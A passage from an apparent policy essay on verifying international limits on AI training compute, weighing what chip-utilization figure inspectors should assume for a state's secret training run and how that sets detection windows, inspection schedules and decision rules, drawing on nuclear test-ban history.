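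The low correction was cautious in that it made a real violation harder to miss, but it also led to a serious accusation based on weak evidence. Doubts about measuring yields also delayed ratification, which would have required the Soviet Union to share geological data and the yields of two calibration tests at each distinct site. Those data could have improved the estimates, though without independent checks they might not have settled the matter.

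### Where the comparison with computing fails

The rock at a nuclear test site doesn't change between tests, and the output of Iran's IR-1 centrifuges stayed near 1 SWU for years. Software can raise the throughput of existing chips much faster. NVIDIA sped up DeepSeek-V3 by 27% in three months, which is nearly as large as the gap between the low and high figures for the IR-1. The IAEA can still use quantities that its advisers recommended in 1977, but a throughput figure in an AI agreement could be out of date before the agreement takes effect.

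For the same reason, calibration would help less with AI training than with nuclear tests. Analysts can use a nuclear test of known yield to learn about the ground under a site, and that knowledge applies to later tests there. A supervised training run would show only what one team achieved with one model and one software version. The same chips might run much faster a year later, or with a different model.

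AI verifiers also lack an agreed record of measurements. The Wisconsin Project took its data on Iran's centrifuges and uranium from IAEA inspection reports, so rival analysts could argue from the same counts. Seismologists had years of recordings from many stations and the published yields of American tests. For AI training, verifiers have only the inconsistent figures that companies choose to publish. Nobody inspects the clusters to confirm those figures, and verifiers have no shared list of training runs from which to calculate typical utilization.

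A late inspection also reveals less about a forbidden training run than about missing plutonium. Plutonium that a state has removed stays missing, so inspectors may still notice the loss months later. A training run leaves every chip in its rack, so inspectors need saved traces or reliable logs to learn what the chips did.

Stored work is also harder to limit under an AI agreement than under a nuclear one. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran could ship enriched uranium abroad or dilute it, and inspectors could weigh what remained. But inspectors could never be sure that the owner of a trained model had deleted every copy.

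## Whether verifiers should plan for the cheater's best case

In the running example, a cheater needs 10^25 FLOP and has 10,000 hidden H100s, and responding to a detected cheater takes 5 days. The detection window is 6.7 days if the chips run at full utilization without failures, and 27.5 days at 40% utilization and 90% availability. Inspectors who visit every suspected site once per window would make 54 rounds a year under the shorter window and 13 under the longer one. The dispute is whether the 41 extra rounds are worth their cost.

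### The argument for best-case figures

The argument needs four premises:

- The cheater chooses its methods after seeing the rules.
- Discovering a run too late costs far more than inspecting too often.
- A secret project can reach high throughput.
- The inspectors and the states they inspect can bear the extra visits.

Harack, Trager and colleagues take this approach in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They assume, among other things, that developers can spread training over many sites with almost no loss of efficiency and that training methods may improve fast. They argue that a scheme that works under these assumptions will probably also work under easier conditions. This is a sensible way to test whether verification is possible, but it doesn't show that inspectors should pay to guard against the hardest case every year.

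A cheater can work out from a published schedule how fast its run has to be. If visits come every 27.5 days, it can look for a coarser number format, more chips or a less demanding model until the run fits between two of them. But a team that gets 40% utilization from its chips will get 40% whatever the inspectors assume. Every cheater can choose when to start, and inspectors can take that advantage away by arriving at random. Random visits that average one every 27.5 days would catch a full-speed run 22% of the time, while a fixed schedule would never catch one that began the day after a visit. However, random visits would catch the slow run only 63% of the time, while a fixed schedule would always catch it.

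Discovering a violation late is clearly worse than wasting an inspection visit, because nobody can undo a finished training run, but it isn't clearly worse than losing the agreement. In Gan's model of a pause, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race, and a country that keeps waiting while its rival breaks out gets 0.6. A rival's breakout lowers a compliant country's payoff by 1.9, and having no agreement lowers it by 1.5. If strict inspection demands raise the chance that talks fail by 10 percentage points, they are worth making on these numbers only if they also lower the chance of an unanswered breakout by about 8 points. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration. Someone who thinks a secret superintelligence would be fatal would set the 0.6 far lower, but would probably also lower the payoff for an open race.

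The evidence is mixed on whether a secret project could train fast. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) treats secret state projects as one of the main threats and expects them to be very good at security. Scher also cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than the computing capacity of eight H100s, and knows of no way to find every cluster that small. A team could probably tune much of its software unseen on such a cluster. But it couldn't rehearse everything, because the communication losses that come with thousands of chips appear only at that scale.

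A ban on frontier research would also leave a cheater with fewer published methods to copy. Scher informally guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though state projects would be the most likely to survive. All this makes it plausible that a secret team could match the best public runs, but not that it could greatly exceed them.

Whether the extra inspections are bearable depends on their type. Shavit's chip-sampling scheme would need only a few hundred inspectors, even assuming full utilization. Cameras and power meters at a declared site run continuously, so a shorter detection window adds almost no burden. Some of the layered checks Baker and colleagues propose, such as whistleblower programs and tracking chips between holders, don't depend on the length of a run.

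Hidden sites have no meters, so inspectors have to visit suspicious buildings, and governments have balked at far fewer visits than 54 a year. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The complete ban failed, though the two sides also disagreed about other things. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required intrusive inspection.

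### The argument for realized figures

Defenders of realized figures can point out that no cluster reaches its peak. That rules out assuming 100% utilization in the same number format, but it doesn't justify assuming 40%, because developers have already demonstrated 56%. A cheater could also run faster by switching to 8-bit numbers. A speed equal to the full 16-bit peak is only about a quarter faster than NVIDIA's best 8-bit benchmark on newer chips, so reaching it on H100s is unlikely but not absurd.

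A better argument is that secrecy slows training, although often by raising the FLOP required rather than by lowering utilization. For example, Kimpson and colleagues simulated ways to disguise a training run at a monitored site. Five of the disguises never fooled their power-meter detector, and a sixth did so at most 3% of the time. The one that often worked made the operator update the model about a third as often for the same amount of text, and the larger updates taught the model less per token.

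Rahman finds a similar loss when a cheater scatters its chips over many small sites linked by ordinary broadband. Each site trains its own copy of the model, and the copies drift apart between exchanges. With 34 sites, the cheater loses 63% of its computation, even though every chip looks busy. At that connection speed, the scattered hardware for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about three times as much as a single cluster.

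But a cheater with one undetected building faces neither kind of friction. Friction justifies a longer detection window only if the verifier has good reason to think that the cheater must hide in a way that causes it.

These tradeoffs also mean that no cheater can have every advantage at once, so planners should check that a real team could carry out each scenario as a whole. It helps if modelers say which of their assumptions favor the cheater, as Rahman does. Rahman assumes that the evader never runs out of fresh training data, is willing to train for about two years, and has sites that always deliver their updates on time. Critics who find the result too alarming can then dispute one of those assumptions instead of the whole conclusion.

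Finally, planning for a very short window can prevent an agreement that would otherwise work. In Gan's game, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout is inversely proportional to the window, and at the start of the pause both countries would accept up to 1.74 times the monitoring they need. If the same limit applied to an agreement on training runs, the two sides could plan for the best publicly demonstrated utilization, 56%. With 97% availability, that gives a window of 16.5 days, which takes 1.66 times as much monitoring as a window of 27.5 days. They would refuse to plan for 6.7 days, which would take 4.1 times as much.

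Opponents of an agreement can exploit best-case assumptions about cheating. The test-ban debates included a dispute over muffling an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. According to Daley, opponents of a ban stressed the assumptions that made this look easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to carry out. Both sides made real technical points, but neither side's preferred standard followed from the science alone.

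The reply is that negotiators' need for a longer window doesn't slow a cheater down. If a cheater can finish in 12 days, an agreement that assumes 27.5 days gives false assurance. Negotiators who find 12 days too short can change something else, such as the response time or the number of chips that may go untracked.

### Three decision rules

The two sides also disagree, usually without saying so, about how to decide under uncertainty. Suppose one round of visits costs $10 million. Planning for the best case then costs $545 million a year, $412 million more than the $133 million for planning around the realized figure. Assume that inspectors always recognize a cluster, and that the cheater knows the schedule and starts the day after a visit. Under the cheaper plan, inspectors then catch every slow run and miss every full-speed one. L is the loss from a missed run.

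| | Nobody attempts a full-speed run | Somebody attempts one |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for the best case | $545 million | $545 million |
| Plan for the realized figure | $133 million | $133 million + L |

A planner who wants to minimize the worst possible loss (the *minimax* rule) compares the larger number in each row. Under this rule, best-case planning is the better choice if L is more than $412 million, which is not much more than the price of the cheater's chips.

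A planner who minimizes expected loss multiplies L by *p*, the yearly chance that somebody attempts a full-speed run. Planning for the cheater's best case is then the better choice only if *p* × L is more than $412 million.

The third rule minimizes *regret*, the difference between what the planner paid and what the best choice in hindsight would have cost. If nobody attempts a full-speed run, best-case planning has a regret of $412 million. If somebody does, realized planning has a regret of L − $412 million. Best-case planning therefore has the smaller maximum regret if L exceeds $824 million.

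The choice flips at a fixed ratio between the loss from a missed run and the extra yearly cost of inspection:

| Rule | Ratio at which the choice flips | L in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize the worst loss | 1 | $412 million |
| Minimize regret | 2 | $824 million |
| Minimize expected loss, p = 1% | 100 | $41 billion |
| Minimize expected loss, p = 0.1% | 1,000 | $412 billion |

Decision rules that ignore probability, such as minimax, favor planning for the cheater's best case for almost any serious violation. But minimax gives verifiers no reason to stop at assuming full utilization, because it would also justify daily visits to guard against a cheater with more chips or better methods.

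A state that uses minimax to decide whether to sign would reject every agreement that a rival might break undetected, because in Gan's game waiting while the rival breaks out (0.6) is worse than racing (1.0). Under the regret rule, it would sign, because refusing a rival who would have complied loses 1.5, while trusting one who cheats loses only 0.4 compared with racing. A state that maximizes expected value would also sign, unless the chance of an unanswered breakout is above 79%.

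Expected loss is the most defensible of the three for setting a schedule, but it requires two numbers that nobody has measured. The loss L also depends on what the forbidden run would produce. By Rahman's figures, a run of 10^25 FLOP is about a quarter the size of the run that trained Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, so failing to detect it would mainly damage trust in the treaty. If better methods made 10^25 FLOP enough to train a model that could automate AI research, L might be in the trillions.

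### Between the two figures

Planning for the best publicly demonstrated figure takes 22 rounds of visits a year and costs $221 million, which is $88 million more than planning for the realized figure. Planning for full utilization costs another $324 million, because cutting a day from the detection window adds more visits when the window is already short.

Suppose the yearly chance of a run faster than the realized figure is 1%, and one in ten of those runs also beats the best public figure. The middle plan then has the lowest expected loss of the three for any L between about $10 billion and $324 billion. This is a strong argument for the middle plan, unless the planner thinks that teams faster than the public record are fairly common or that a missed run would be a catastrophe.

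The published utilization figure needs a margin because companies don't publish everything, and a treaty that restricted research would reduce the number of new results published while a secret team kept improving. NVIDIA's 27% gain in three months gives some idea of how large the margin should be. Unlike an allowance for better training methods, this margin has a limit, because the physical ceiling of 80% is only 1.43 times the best 16-bit figure of 56%. With a margin of 25%, the planner would assume 70% utilization, which gives a run time of 17.2 days, a window of 12.2 days and 30 rounds of visits a year.

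The planner could instead choose a low percentile of run time. Expected loss then also shows which percentile to use:

yearly cost = 365 × c / w + p × L × F(w)

Here *c* is the cost of one round of visits, *w* is the number of days between rounds, *p* is now the yearly chance that somebody attempts any forbidden run, and F(w) is the chance that the true window is shorter than *w*. More frequent visits raise the first term and lower the second. The next table gives the interval with the lowest yearly cost for c = $10 million and p = 1%, using the earlier ranges for the inputs, with the chance that the cheater goes undetected in brackets.

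| Loss from a missed run | FLOP requirement and chip count fixed | All four inputs uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 17 days (2%) | 13.5 days (26%) |
| $1 trillion | 13.5 days (0.2%) | 4.5 days (7%) |

When inspectors know the chip count and a rule fixes the requirement, raising the loss tenfold shortens the interval by only about three days, so governments that disagree widely about the stakes could still agree on a schedule. When all four inputs are uncertain, the same disagreement changes the interval by a factor of three, and inspectors miss one run in 14 even on the tighter schedule.

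The main weakness of a percentile is that it treats the cheater's speed as a random draw. The governments most likely to attempt a secret run are those that expect to be fast. So the planner should use the range of speeds among states that might try, which is probably higher and narrower than the range among all large training runs.

### Different figures for different tasks

A verifier can use different throughput figures for different purposes. Inspection schedules have to work against anyone who might cheat, but predictions of what deters a cheater depend on how long that cheater expects to need. A cautious cheater will base that estimate on the throughput its own engineers have measured.

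In Gan's game, a country complies if the chance of discovery in time is at least

(payoff from an unanswered breakout − payoff from cooperation) / (payoff from an unanswered breakout − payoff after discovery)

With the illustrative payoffs, the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating is (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. Suppose the verifier takes 60 days on average to discover a run. In the standing example, a cheater who expects 40% utilization and 90% availability faces a 37% chance of discovery in time, or 50% if it also allows two weeks for mistakes, so it is deterred. A cheater who is sure of full speed faces only an 11% chance, so it goes ahead. With 90% availability, cheaters are deterred if they expect utilization below 46%. The same inspections could therefore deter an ordinary team but not an excellent one.

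Deterrence also sets a lower standard than assurance. With a 32% chance of detection, about two thirds of actual attempts would still succeed. Gan calculates the monitoring needed to limit that share to any chosen level, and limiting it to 10% takes six times as much monitoring as deterrence does. In the example, that is more than three times what either country would pay.

Deterrence can fail for reasons unrelated to speed. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project gives a secret project less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough, and concludes that it wouldn't be worth attempting. A reader of the group's blog objected that China might value slowing the United States for its own sake, in which case it would gain from signing and cheating even if the secret project failed. In Gan's terms, this would raise the payoff after discovery. If that payoff were 2.0 instead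 of 1.0, deterrence would require a 58% chance of discovery.

A government should assume low utilization when it accuses someone of exceeding a compute limit. Suppose inspectors find the 10,000 hidden H100s, and power records show that they have been running for 15 days. At full speed they would have done 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds a limit of 10^25. At 40% utilization and 90% availability they would have done 4.6 × 10^24, less than half the limit. A government that relied on the full-speed figure to allege that the limit had already been exceeded could easily be wrong, much as American officials probably were about Soviet test yields. It could still accuse the owner of hiding a cluster.

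Governments can't wait for that level of proof before deciding to intervene. At the best demonstrated speed, the run would have 6.5 days left on day 15, barely enough for a 5-day response. A government might reasonably demand an immediate halt that day because the run could be nearly finished, while accusing the owner only of what the slow figure supports.

### When the choice matters

Scheduled checks are certain to stop a run only if it lasts longer than the response time plus the interval between checks. The choice of figure therefore decides feasibility when

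fast run time < response time + interval between checks < slow run time

The schedule works under either assumption if even the fast run takes longer than verifiers need to detect it, and fails under both if even the slow run finishes sooner.

A short run on many chips can easily fall in between. Suppose the cheater has 30,000 hidden H100s instead of 10,000 and still needs 10^25 FLOP.

| Assumption | Run time | Window with a 5-day response |
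|---|---|---|
| Full utilization, no failures | 3.9 days | none |
| 56% utilization, 97% availability | 7.2 days | 2.2 days |
| 40% utilization, 90% availability | 10.8 days | 5.8 days |

Even with continuous monitoring, the assumed utilization determines whether there is any detection window for clusters of about 23,000 to 65,000 H100s. Larger clusters finish training within the 5 days allowed for a response on either assumption. A planner who takes the cheater's best case seriously would therefore try to find the cluster before training starts. This could work, because a site with 30,000 H100s draws about three times the power at which satellites reliably find data centers. The planner could also try to shorten the response from 5 days to 3, which would leave a window of almost a day even for a full-speed run at that site.

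The case is different when an evader runs relatively few chips for years. Rahman describes one who spreads 544 H100-generation chips over 34 sites, each small enough to escape registration under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The hardware costs about $31 million and reaches 10^25 FLOP in about two years. That pace requires each chip to run at 40% of its 8-bit peak, about the best that anyone has publicly demonstrated. The run would take more than four years at the 19% that NVIDIA measured for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s, and one year at the physical ceiling.

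Even a one-year detection window leaves time for several rounds of inspections, so the schedule is workable under any plausible utilization assumption. The difficulty is finding 34 small sites at all. A verifier would gain more from tracking chips and paying whistleblowers than from determining whether the window is one year or four.

Utilization still affects whether the evader would try. Rahman puts the longest worthwhile run at 740 days, assuming that a treaty slows progress in chips, methods and spending without stopping it. A four-year run is well beyond that. But an evader who expected 19% utilization could buy more chips to shorten the run, and the cost would still be small for a government.

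### Who sets and revises the figure

The figures of three and seven inspections in the 1963 talks were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. In an AI agreement, engineers could measure how fast skilled teams can train on given chips, and governments could then choose the margin or percentile.

A technical body with staff from the signatory states, like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, is the obvious choice to make the measurements. It would need clusters to test on. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that industry and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly lead a consortium on AI verification. The consortium would set up hardware testbeds for government, companies and nonprofits. Companies have to take part because they know the most about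 throughput, but they also benefit from a low figure, since it means fewer inspections.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls for exercises in which experts try to defeat a verification system. To test throughput, an exercise could give several independent teams the same declared cluster and a few months to train a model as fast as they can. Daley suggests rules for such tests, including threat models agreed in advance, disclosed funding, independent replication and published confidence intervals. A trusted panel would publish the conclusions, including the speed achieved, but keep sensitive methods secret, including the code used to achieve it.

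These tests would have to be quick. Scientists took two decades to develop the verification system for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but Daley argues that AI needs short cycles with frequent revisions. Gan shows how a fixed standard becomes outdated as the catch-up time shrinks. A secret program that starts a year into the example pause needs only 8.6 months to catch up, so inspectors who discover it after 10 months would meet a one-year standard but still be too late.

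*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recommends starting with an incomplete verification system that has the authority to close its gaps quickly once the political will exists. For throughput, this suggests that the treaty should set the procedure and dates for revising the figure and let the technical body choose the figure. The treaty would also need a default if the parties can't agree on a new figure. Setting the default at the physical ceiling would give a state that wanted fewer inspections a reason to agree on a new figure, but it would also give a state that wanted more inspections a reason to delay agreement.
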